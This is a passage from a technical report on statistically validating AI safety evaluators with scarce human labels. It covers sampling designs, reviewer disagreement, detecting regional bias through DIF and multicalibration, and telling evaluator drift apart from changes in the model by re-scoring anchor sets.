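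When labels are scarce, it matters how many fall on harmful outputs and how many on harmless ones. The two groups contribute unequally to the error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, as its variance formula shows. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for an evaluator that is accurate on both groups. With "harmful" as the positive class, it is

$$\frac{\text{harmless labels}}{\text{harmful labels}} \approx \frac{1-\text{raw rate}}{\text{raw rate}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}}.$$

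The first factor gives more labels to the group the evaluator finds more often, and the second to the group it misjudges more often. For Model A, the ratio is 6.4 × 0.71, or about 4.5, so of 200 labels, about 164 should go to harmless outputs and 36 to harmful ones.

The table compares this with an even split and with 200 random labels, using 5,000 verdicts for each model. It shows the half-width of the 95% interval in percentage points, followed by the numbers of harmful and harmless labels.

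| How the 200 labels fall | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | ± 4.7 (100 and 100) | ± 7.3 (100 and 100) |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | ± 3.9 (36 and 164) | ± 5.6 (23 and 177) |
| Random sample, on average | ± 3.9 (20 and 180) | ± 5.5 (12 and 188) |

The rule is much better than an even split but no better than a plain random sample. For Model B it is very slightly worse than random sampling, because it uses the raw rate in place of the unknown violation rate. The rule therefore mainly helps developers that would otherwise have built a balanced calibration set.

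The rule is also hard to follow because nobody knows whether an output is harmful until a reviewer has labelled it. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the two error rates from a pilot of about 10 harmful and 10 harmless outputs, then dividing the remaining labels. But finding 10 harmful outputs at random takes about 100 labels at a violation rate of 10%, and about 1,000 at 1%.

Sensitivity cannot be estimated from flagged outputs alone. Two thirds of Model A's flagged outputs are harmful, so labeling them finds harmful outputs quickly, but the evaluator caught every one of them, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Adding harmful outputs from an older red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to provoke harm) avoids this problem, but the sensitivity estimate then describes a different mix of outputs.

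### Random, stratified and uncertainty-driven sampling

The developer knows the evaluator's verdict on every output before any labelling, so it can divide the labels between flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose the evaluator flags 675 of Model A's 5,000 outputs. Reviewers label 100 of the flagged outputs and 100 of the 4,325 unflagged ones, and find 67 harmful outputs in the first group and 1 in the second. Treating the 200 labels as a random sample of all 5,000 outputs would give a violation rate of 34%.

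The developer can correct this by weighting each labelled output by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each labelled output in the flagged group represents 6.75 outputs, and each in the unflagged group represents 43.25. The estimate is (67 × 6.75 + 1 × 43.25) / 5,000, or 9.9%. Kim combines such weights with predictions based on the evaluator's verdicts. The resulting estimate stays valid in large samples even if those predictions are poor, because the developer set the selection probabilities and knows them exactly.

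This design makes much better use of 200 labels. The half-widths below are calculated with the standard formula for stratified samples and the true rates in the running example.

| Design with 200 labels per model | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample with PPI++ | ± 2.8 | ± 2.8 | ± 4.0 |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged, weighted | ± 2.3 | ± 1.9 | ± 3.0 |

The chance of detecting the four-point improvement rises from about a half to about three quarters, and around 230 labels per model would raise it to 80%. The labels on Model B now give as much precision as about three times as many random labels would without an evaluator. This gain can exceed the factor-of-two bound because that bound assumes random sampling. Human labellers would mark nearly all unflagged outputs "harmless", so most labels in a random sample would only confirm what the developer could have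 predicted. Labelling more of the flagged outputs puts more of the labels where the answer is uncertain.

The table understates how far the interval extends upwards, because a sample of unflagged outputs can easily contain no harmful ones. Only about 0.4% of Model B's unflagged outputs are harmful, so a sample of 100 would contain none of them about seven times in ten. The developer could not then conclude that the evaluator misses nothing, because finding no harm in 100 outputs is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, which would add 2.5 points to the overall violation rate. If missed harms are the main worry, more of the labels should go to unflagged outputs.

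Developers can also stratify by topic or by the property under test. Kim considers two equal groups of 500 outputs, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and a target equivalent to 200 human labels. The best division is 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. One sampling rate for both groups would need about 101, while a poor division that also meets the target uses 195. Across Kim's examples, stratifying saved at most 12.9% compared with a single rate, and barely 2% when the evaluator's quality differed less between groups. These savings are small because Kim assumes that human labels vary equally in both groups. Flagged and unflagged outputs differ enormously in this respect, which is why dividing by verdict does so much more. (A developer that wants a separate estimate for each topic needs enough labels in each one, whatever the best division for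 the overall rate.)

Dorner and colleagues also checked whether dividing a test by topic would lift their bound, by calculating the factor separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged a stronger model, the factor stayed below two in every subject. When stronger models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama-3.1-405B.

Uncertainty-driven sampling applies the same idea to each output separately. If the evaluator returns a probability of harm, P, the most precise design labels each output with a chance proportional to the square root of P(1 − P). This chance is highest when P is near 50% and lowest when P is near 0 or 100%. But the evaluator may be confidently wrong. If it gives a harmful response a probability close to zero because the response includes a warning, reviewers will rarely see that response. If reviewers never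 label confident verdicts, no weighting can account for the harms missed among them.

Small chances of selection also produce large weights. If reviewers find that an output with a 1 in 500 chance of selection is harmful, that one label adds 10 percentage points to the estimate for 5,000 outputs. Using half of the 200 labels on outputs chosen completely at random limits this effect. Every output then has at least a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so a single label can add no more than 1 point.

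Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, study a platform that uses earlier votes to choose which two models people compare next. They show that without inverse-probability weights, the models compared most often can distort the ranking even with unlimited data. They also prove that some random sampling must continue unless the evaluator is perfect, though a better evaluator reduces the amount needed. In their synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Their results concern preferences between models, not rare harms, but the need for continued random sampling also applies to rare harms, because targeted sampling overlooks harmful outputs that the evaluator confidently rates as safe.

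### What can go wrong with very few labels

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition (here, each target model). The accompanying software, evalstats, chooses statistical methods that performed well in simulations with fewer than 100 items. Both the recommended 30 labels and the software's minimum of 15 are too few for rare harms. At a violation rate of 6%, a random sample of 30 outputs contains about two harmful ones on average, and none 16% of the time. With 15 outputs, the chance of finding none is 40%.

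Small samples can also make an evaluator look perfect. If the old evaluator kept its error rates on Model B, it would agree with the reviewers on every output in about one in five random samples of 30. PPI would then treat the evaluator as error-free. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the labelled set, a false alarm and a missed harm, so that the correction accounts for some disagreement. Developers who do this should say so when they report the result.

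Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap redraws the data many times, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages, using 20 messages with known answers. The usual bootstrap interval should have contained the true difference between two prompts 95% of the time, but did so only 88% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt, without any statistics, picked a worse one 43% of the time.

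Arawjo's caution about resampling conflicts with Martinon and colleagues' recommendation to use a resampling method when there are fewer than 50 labels. For rare harms, Arawjo's caution seems right. If a labelled sample contains no missed harms, redrawing from it can't produce one, so the resulting interval doesn't account for them. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single yes/no rate, still has some width when the sample contains no missed harms.

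Arawjo and Kim also differ on when an evaluator is good enough. In the simulations behind Arawjo's cut-off of ρ² = 0.2, an evaluator at that level made each human label worth as little as 1.06 labels used alone. The average was about 1.6 at a ρ² of 0.4 and about 2.3 at 0.6. Kim argues that even a modest ρ² reduces the number of labels needed. Kim's view makes sense if a developer has already run the evaluator on every output, because using its verdicts then takes almost no extra work and even a small gain is worthwhile. Arawjo's threshold makes more sense for deciding whether to build an evaluator.

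### When reviewers disagree

All these calculations treat each human label as correct, but two careful reviewers may disagree. The developer therefore has to choose between labelling more outputs once each and labelling fewer outputs several times each.

Suppose 80% of reviewers would call a given output harmful for 10% of outputs, and 5% would for the other 90%. If an output counts as harmful when most reviewers would call it harmful, the violation rate is 10%. With one reviewer per output, the average result is 12.5%, because more harmless outputs are labeled harmful than harmful outputs are labeled harmless. The mistaken "harmful" labels also make evaluators look worse than they are, so an evaluator that matched the majority view on every output would appear to have a sensitivity of only 64%.

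Taking the majority of three reviewers gives 9.6%, which is much closer, but it requires three ratings per output. With 200 ratings in total, the typical error is about the same with one reviewer per output (3.4 points) as with three (3.6 points). With 1,000 ratings, three reviewers per output is clearly better (1.7 points against 2.7), because labeling more outputs reduces random error but not the bias of single labels.

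*Forest vs Tree* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined the trade-off between more items and more raters per item in datasets where many people had rated each item. For every dataset, 1,000 or fewer total ratings were enough to compare models reliably on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than 10 raters per item. The best balance depended on the measure, and measures sensitive to the full spread of opinion benefited most from extra raters. A developer estimating a violation rate from majority verdicts may not need 10 reviewers per output, because a majority verdict discards most of that spread.

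Choosing outputs for second opinions at random avoids biasing the labels in the evaluator's favour. Asking for a second opinion only when the first reviewer and the evaluator disagree might save effort, but it would introduce this bias, because reviewers could correct the first reviewer's mistakes that counted against the evaluator but not mistakes the evaluator also made.

More reviewers cannot settle a question that has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They separate three sources of variation in human labels:

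- Reviewers may interpret the output or the policy differently.
- They may make mistakes, for example through inattention.
- They may consider both answers reasonable but have to choose one.

A single label doesn't show whether a reviewer thought only that label fit or would have accepted either. Suppose 30% of reviewers think only "harmful" fits an output, 30% think only "harmless" fits, and 40% would accept either. If four fifths of that last group choose "harmless" when forced to pick, 38% of all reviewers say "harmful" and the majority label is "harmless". If four fifths choose "harmful" instead, perhaps because the instructions stress caution, 62% say "harmful" and the majority label flips, even though no reviewer's view of the output has changed.

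An evaluator may resolve an ambiguous output differently from the human labelers, and the developer would then record a difference in habit as an error. This could matter in safety tests because *Beyond Attack Success Rate* found that ambiguous or partial outputs are common among difficult cases. If a new model produces more borderline outputs than the old one, the evaluator's apparent sensitivity and specificity will change even if the evaluator handles clear cases equally well. PPI cannot correct for this because it treats the human labels as correct.

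The usual agreement checks can also lead researchers to choose a worse evaluator. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of public online comments. The evaluator they selected using those checks performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

They propose asking reviewers to select every answer they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option collects the same information if the instructions say to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The developer then has to decide how many reviewers must accept "harmful" before an output counts as a violation. In the example above, 70% of reviewers accept "harmful", but only 30% consider it the only reasonable answer. The output is a violation if the policy requires most reviewers to accept "harmful", but not if it requires most to reject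 "harmless". Either rule is defensible, but the developer has to apply the same one to both model generations, since switching would change the human standard.

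## How is bias found in particular kinds of input?

To find bias in particular kinds of input, a developer groups the outputs, for example by language or harm category, and compares the evaluator's verdicts with human labels in each group. An evaluator can be accurate overall and still be wrong in every group, because overstated harm in one can cancel understated harm in another. Checking each group takes many more labels than correcting an overall rate, so a developer with a few hundred labels can expect to find only large biases in common groups.

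### How regional errors cancel

Suppose an evaluator overstates harm by 4 points on long responses and understates it by 4 points on short ones. Half of the old model's responses are long, compared with 80% of the new model's.

| | Long responses | Short responses | Old model (50% long) | New model (80% long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 5% | 12% | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Raw rate | 9% | 8% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
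| Bias, in points | +4 | −4 | 0 | +2.4 |

The overall bias is the average of the regional biases, weighted by each region's share of the outputs. For the new model, that is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4, or 2.4 points. The true violation rate fell by a quarter while the evaluator's raw rate rose slightly, even though its bias on each kind of response stayed the same.

Running both models on the same prompts would keep the mix of topics and request languages constant, but response lengths could still differ because they depend on the target model. A PPI++ correction that uses labels from a random sample of the new model's responses would still estimate the overall rate without bias, since those labels reflect the new mix. The developer needs the evaluator's error rate on each kind of input to reuse the old model's labels or to report a rate for a single category of harm.

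### When the policy differs from what the evaluator learned

An evaluator that ignores a developer's own policy can make errors in opposite directions. Alloula and colleagues gave their 13 evaluators a definition under which any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. An evaluator that kept to the usual standard instead would overstate harm in the first category and understate it in the second. The researchers also tried a stricter definition, under which even neutral information about any of five harm categories was unsafe.

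On 779 items in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the evaluators changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

The evaluators seem to have interpreted the definitions correctly but still judged by what they had learned in training. Removing the original definition from the prompt hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests their verdicts hadn't depended on it. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and did not mention safety, the evaluators changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new definitions. Most could also apply an absurd definition in which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya model, which misjudged 15% to 45% of items that were unsafe by ordinary standards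 but safe under the ball-sports definition.

Missing knowledge was easier to fix. In another test, annotators wrote 194 English requests whose safety depended on slang or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct) by 0.06. GPT-OSS's score rose by 0.09, but Qwen3's fell slightly. Explaining local terms in the multilingual set gave no consistent benefit, probably because most evaluators could already interpret the terms.

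These experiments mainly tested verdicts on users' requests, though the results for model responses were similar. They suggest first checking categories where the developer's policy differs from common industry standards and topics newer than the evaluator's training data.

### Choosing the regions

The easiest ways to divide the target model's outputs are by harm category and by language, because the developer usually knows both from the prompt. But neither will reveal an evaluator error that depends on how the target model writes. Dividing the outputs by style or length can, although it may miss errors that depend on the subject.

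Any of these divisions can also miss an error that occurs only in a combination, such as long responses in Korean. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five harm categories, four languages and two lengths make 40 combinations, so 200 labels would provide only five for each.

The setting of a conversation can matter as much as the kind of harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations, about half in retail and half in telecoms. Two of the metrics concerned safety. One was how consistently the voice agent asked for confirmation when it should have, and the other was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that it took only after explicit confirmation. Higher scores on both mean a safer agent.

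| Safety metric | Humans | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when required, telecoms | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Asked for confirmation when required, retail | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Irreversible actions confirmed first, telecoms | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Irreversible actions confirmed first, retail | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

In telecoms, humans and evaluators differed more on these metrics, in absolute terms, than on any others scored from 0 to 1. In retail the gaps were much smaller, and for GPT-4.1 several other metrics had larger gaps. The paper describes the humans as stricter on safety, but by its own definitions they rated the agent as much safer than the evaluators did. One likely reason is that the evaluators sometimes counted it as a failure when the agent transferred a customer to a person, which is the right response to some telecoms problems, such as a locked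 SIM card.

The human scores in the table come from one annotator, but the other two also gave high safety scores in telecoms. The study compared averages rather than verdicts on individual conversations, so its results don't show each evaluator's sensitivity and specificity. Still, they show the risk of validating an evaluator in one setting and using it in another. Across ten metrics, the correlation between GPT-4.1's average scores and the human ones was 0.91 in retail but only 0.30 in telecoms.

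A developer can also look for bias without choosing the kinds of input in advance. One way is to use a clustering algorithm to group outputs by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Reviewers then label a sample from each cluster. This may reveal bias in a kind of input that nobody had thought of, but the clusters may follow topics when the evaluator's errors depend on something else, such as whether a warning comes before the harmful part of a response.

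*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes mathematically what a search through embeddings can miss. Part of the bias that can remain in a group depends on how much of the evaluator's error the embeddings fail to capture, multiplied by how much of the group's membership they fail to capture. If either quantity is small, this part of the bias is small too, so the search can work even when the embeddings don't identify the group, as long as they capture the pattern of errors. If both are large, a serious bias can remain, and the paper proves that no search of the same embeddings can rule it out.

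Another way is to run several evaluators on the same outputs and send the ones they disagree on to human reviewers. This needs no human labels until the last step, but it misses errors that the evaluators share. In the voice-agent study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave almost identical safety scores in telecoms, so this method would have missed the largest error. It would instead have flagged a retail metric for unnecessary confirmations, on which GPT-4.1 gave a score of about 0.97 in one configuration and GPT-5 gave about 0.25.

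Shared errors are probably common, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because evaluators trained to similar safety standards are likely to make the same mistakes wherever a policy departs from those standards. A developer should therefore also label some outputs that all the evaluators agree on.

### Comparing outputs of equal harm

A region with a higher raw rate may simply contain more harm. Test designers face the same problem when two groups of students perform differently on an exam question. They look for differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains that DIF occurs when people in different groups who have about equal knowledge and skill perform substantially differently on a question. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from "impact", a difference in performance between groups that have not been matched on ability.

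For a safety evaluator, the equivalent question is whether equally harmful outputs get different verdicts for different kinds of input. Suppose reviewers label 400 outputs in English and 400 in French.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs flagged | 16 of 320 (5%) | 54 of 360 (15%) |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 72 of 80 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| All outputs flagged | 88 of 400 (22%) | 92 of 400 (23%) |

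The target model's outputs are harmful 20% of the time in English but only 10% of the time in French. The raw rates are almost equal, making the model look equally safe in both languages, because the evaluator flags harmless French outputs three times as often as harmless English ones.

The Mantel–Haenszel method, one of the standard tests for DIF, combines the comparisons at each level of harm into a single odds ratio. At each level, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged French outputs, $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for English, and $n$ the total. Then

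$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\sum a\,d/n}{\sum b\,c/n} = \frac{54\times304/680 + 38\times8/120}{306\times16/680 + 2\times72/120} \approx 3.2.$$

The odds of a flag are therefore about 3.2 times as high for a French output as for an English one with the same human label. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, puts an exam question in its most serious DIF category if the odds ratio is at least about 1.9 in either direction and is beyond about 1.5 by a statistically significant margin. This evaluator would fall in that category.

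A developer should also look at the two rows separately, because extra flags on harmless French outputs and missed flags on harmful ones would partly cancel out in a single odds ratio.

DIF does not prove bias. Zieky gives the example of a maths test with many algebra questions and few on geometry. Matching students by total score mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question may show DIF. Matching outputs by a harmful-or-harmless label can cause a similar problem, because harmful outputs in one language may be less severe than those in another. Finer human grades of severity would help. If different reviewers label each language, the DIF could also come from differences between the reviewers.

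ETS has people review questions in its most serious category of possible bias before deciding whether to keep them. If a question is flagged only after students have taken the test, the reviewers include people who did not work on the test. A developer could similarly ask independent reviewers to read outputs from the kind of input where the evaluator's scores look suspicious before concluding that the evaluator is biased.

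If human labels are too scarce, a developer could match outputs by the average verdict of several evaluators, much as test designers match students by total score. But that makes the check partly circular, because the evaluators used for matching may have the same bias. ETS reduces this problem by removing suspicious questions from the matching score and repeating the analysis. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that this step helps when most DIF favors the same group but can make detection worse when DIF is balanced between the groups. Evaluator bias would be balanced if some evaluators were stricter on French outputs and others were more lenient. Removing suspicious evaluators also cannot correct a bias that all the evaluators share.

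Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a version of this test to nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. They used 5,990 comments aimed at 14 identity groups and matched the comments using scores based on human ratings. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall strictness would predict. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected.

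For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally needed more evidence of hatefulness than expected, while the less capable ones needed less. Moving to a more capable evaluator could therefore reverse the direction of a regional difference. Because people wrote these comments, the results are weaker evidence about how models judge AI outputs. The differences are also measured relative to each model's average strictness, so they will tend to go in both directions whatever the model's overall bias.

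### Multicalibration

An evaluator that returns a probability of harm is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm occurs. For example, 30% of the outputs it scores at 0.3 should be harmful. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires this to hold in every region as well as overall. For every region $g$ and every band of scores $I$,

$$\big|\,\text{average of (human label} - \text{score) in region } g \text{ and band } I\,\big| \le \text{a small tolerance},$$

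with labels counted as 1 or 0, as in PPI. The formal version in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* allows larger errors in rare regions.

Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 0.3 to each of 100 outputs, 50 lists and 50 stories. Reviewers find that 10 of the lists and 20 of the stories are harmful. The score is correct overall, because 30 of the 100 outputs are harmful, but it is 0.1 too high for lists and 0.1 too low for stories. Scoring lists at 0.2 and stories at 0.4 would fix both errors.

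*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tested a method that searches for such errors and adjusts the scores. The evaluator predicted which of two responses people would prefer, and the researchers measured its errors by the order of the responses, their relative length and whether they came from the evaluator's own model family. The method's median reductions in these errors were 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Other methods achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively.

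Telling the method which groups to check reduced the errors further on every dataset. On a set of about 73,900 comparisons with safety-related prompts, doing so roughly halved the remaining error for length. Developers should therefore name the groups they already suspect of bias, even if they also search for unknown ones.

These results may not carry over to harm verdicts, because the labels for the safety-related prompts recorded which response was more helpful, not which was safer. The method also needs far more data than most developers will have for rare harms. After the adjustment, the error for response order was 2.8% on that large dataset but 13.4% on one with only 709 comparisons, although some of the 13.4% may be noise from measuring on so few examples.

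DIF and multicalibration can give different answers about the same evaluator. DIF compares the evaluator's verdicts across regions for outputs with the same human label, while multicalibration compares the human labels for outputs with the same evaluator score. Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in two regions whose violation rates are 20% and 2%. It shows no DIF, but 82% of its flags are correct in the first region and only 27% in the second. If it gives every flagged output the same probability of harm, that probability must be wrong in at least one region.

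DIF seems to be a better diagnostic than multicalibration for comparing model generations. An evaluator can stop being multicalibrated without treating any output differently, because the share of its flags that are correct falls as the model gets safer. Multicalibration is more useful for estimating how much harm each region contains, if the developer has labels from the new model.

### How scarce labels limit the search

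Suppose reviewers label 20 outputs in a region and the evaluator gets two of them wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 30%. The evaluator's true error rate in this region could be lower than usual or far higher.

Those 20 labels also provide almost no information about missed harms. Estimating a sensitivity of around 0.90 to within 10 points takes about 35 harmful outputs. If 6% of outputs in that region are violations, finding that many means labelling nearly 600 at random. False alarms are easier to study. A developer needs about 140 harmless outputs from each of two regions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in specificity between 0.95 in one and 0.85 in the other. Using more of the labels on flagged outputs, with the weights described earlier, would give more information for the same number of labels.

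Testing many regions also makes false alarms more likely. Even if the evaluator is equally accurate everywhere, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study published by the testing organisation ACT, notes that when a DIF analysis flags only about 5% of exam questions, many of those flags could be false alarms. Sachdeva and Boudol's 82 significant results out of 126 are much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce only about 13 even at a 10% significance level.

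The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 regions, each test uses a 0.25% level instead of 5%, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. But this makes real problems much easier to miss. Suppose the evaluator's usual error rate is 5% and it rises to 20% in a region with 20 labels. A single test at the 5% level flags the region if it finds at least four errors, which would happen 59% of the time. The correction raises the threshold to six errors, which would be reached only 20% of the time.

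The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged regions, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The developer then flags every region up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and none of the larger ones meets its threshold, this procedure flags three regions, while Bonferroni flags only one.

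For a first search, the less strict procedure usually makes more sense, because the developer can check each flagged region with new labels before acting. The new labels matter because the regions that look worst in a first sample will often look worse than they are. A region that passes has not been cleared, either. Zwick found that ETS's rule for its most serious category often missed DIF even in large samples. (Testing the same regions repeatedly over time needs a further adjustment, since each new test is another chance of a false alarm.)

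### Borrowing information across regions

A developer could estimate each region's error rate from its own labels, which is noisy, or use the overall rate everywhere, which ignores regional differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It moves each region's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the region has fewer labels.

For example, suppose the overall error rate is 5% and true regional rates typically differ from it by about 3.4 percentage points. A standard model then counts this information as 40 extra labels in each region, two of them errors.

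| Errors observed in the region | Region's own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | (2 + 2) / (20 + 40) = 6.7% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | (20 + 2) / (200 + 40) = 9.2% |

Both regions have the same observed rate, but the second keeps most of its difference from the average because it has more evidence. The figure of 40 comes from how much the regional rates vary beyond what chance would produce. The smaller this extra variation is, the more the model pulls each region's estimate toward the average.

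*An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach to Mantel-Haenszel* (Zwick, Thayer and Lewis, 1997) applied this idea to exam questions. It assumed that the true amounts of DIF across questions follow a normal distribution, then combined that distribution with the evidence for each question. This gives the probability that a question belongs in each ETS category, which is more informative than a pass or fail. A developer could likewise report, for example, a 30% chance that the evaluator's specificity in French is below 0.90.

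Partial pooling works best when the developer has no particular reason to expect one region to differ from the rest, because it can hide an unusual region. If the evaluator's true error rate in a region is 30%, reviewers would find about six errors in 20 labels, but the pooled estimate would be (6 + 2) / (20 + 40), or 13%. A region with a known reason to differ, such as a language the evaluator handles poorly, should therefore have its own labels or be pooled only with similar regions. Sensitivity and specificity also need separate models. Because most outputs are harmless, a combined error rate could look low even in a region where the evaluator misses most of the harm.

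## How can a changed evaluator be told apart from a changed model?

A developer can check whether the evaluator has changed by having it re-score the same human-labelled outputs. The target model cannot alter those outputs, so a systematic change in their scores must come from the evaluator. In the most detailed test of this approach, re-scoring 200 outputs detected a real change of evaluator in 83% to 100% of simulated runs, while re-scoring 50 outputs at longer intervals detected it in only 7%. Developers still need new labels to find out whether an unchanged evaluator has started to misjudge a new model's outputs.

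### Why a change in the score is ambiguous

Suppose a developer scores a sample of Model A's outputs every week with a hosted evaluator, and the raw rate rises from 13.5% to 17%. If the evaluator hasn't changed, the true violation rate has risen from 10% to about 14%. But the raw rate could also rise this much if the model stayed the same and a provider update lowered the evaluator's specificity from 0.95 to 0.91. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A developer who guesses wrong could withdraw a model that is fine or dismiss a real decline in safety as a change in the evaluator.

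An anchor set can partly distinguish a changed evaluator from a changed model. Suppose the developer has 100 harmful and 100 harmless anchors, and the evaluator originally flagged 90 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless. If only the target model has changed, the evaluator will still flag about 90 and 5. If the evaluator's specificity has fallen to 0.91, it will flag about 9 of the harmless anchors. To compare two generations, the developer can have the evaluator score the anchors when it tests Model A and again when it tests Model B.

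The counts will vary a little even if nothing has changed, because many evaluators do not give identical scores twice. When Zhang and Yang had the same evaluator version score the same research proposals twice, the rank correlation between the two passes was between 0.68 and 0.82 for most versions, and 0.34 for one. A developer should therefore score the anchors at least twice with the original evaluator to learn how much its scores vary between passes.

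### How many anchors a single check needs

Re-scoring the same outputs is efficient because differences between outputs cancel out. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studied 12 hosted models that graded student essays, and it covered five version changes. Each change made the grading harsher or more lenient, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A paired test on 20 essays scored by both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

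Sunkavalli also tried monitoring the evaluator's agreement with human graders instead of its average score. With 20 essays, this detected the 133-point change 77% of the time. It also did not show whether the evaluator had become harsher or more lenient, which a developer needs to know to correct for the change. Sunkavalli used a smaller fixed set of 12 essays as a basic check that each hosted model was still the same one. During the study, a provider withdrew one of the models, which then responded to none of the 12.

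Yes/no safety verdicts need more anchors than essay grades because each verdict carries less information. Suppose an updated evaluator flags an extra 5% of harmless outputs and changes no other verdicts. An exact paired test at the 5% significance level needs at least six changed verdicts in the same direction to detect this, and about 160 harmless anchors give an 80% chance of seeing that many. Anchors still save a lot of labelling, since comparing two separate samples of harmless outputs would take about 430 in each.

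### Accumulating evidence by betting

A paired test suits a developer who checks the evaluator once, at release. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers the harder case of a developer who monitors a deployed model continuously and wants to know, soon after its score falls, whether the model or the evaluator is responsible. Li's system uses a cheap evaluator to score every output and a stronger one, which costs eight times as much per call, to score a random sample. The evaluators score several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

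At regular intervals, such as after every fifth output, the system draws one anchor at random and has the stronger evaluator score it. It then compares this score with the anchor's human label:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{evaluator's score} - \text{human label} + 1}{2}.$$

A gap of 0.5 means that the evaluator and the human agree, and a lower gap means that the evaluator was harsher. The baseline is the original evaluator's average gap over the whole anchor set. The evaluator does not have to agree with people at the start, because the test measures only departures from this baseline.

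Evidence that the evaluator has become harsher starts at 1. Each anchor multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(\text{baseline} - \text{gap}),$$

where λ is zero or more. A parallel process, with the sign of the bracket reversed, looks for an evaluator that has become more lenient. (Li's text describes the two directions the wrong way round, but the formulas are clear.) The evidence behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets that the evaluator has changed, with λ as the size of the bet. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the same approach to detect changes in how a model behaves.

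The table works through four anchors with a baseline of 0.5 and a constant λ of 1.

| Human label | Evaluator's score | Gap | Multiplier for "harsher" | Evidence for "harsher" | Evidence for "more lenient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.406 | 0.656 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.230 | 0.738 |

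Neither process has accumulated much evidence. If the evaluator scored every anchor 0.25 below its human label, each anchor would multiply the evidence for "harsher" by 1.125, and the evidence would reach 100 after 40 anchors. Doubling the bet, λ, would reduce this to 21 anchors, but an anchor scored 0.25 above its label would then cut the evidence by a quarter instead of an eighth. Li's system sets λ from the size and consistency of the earlier gaps, and caps it so the evidence can never become negative.

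### Why the developer can check at every step

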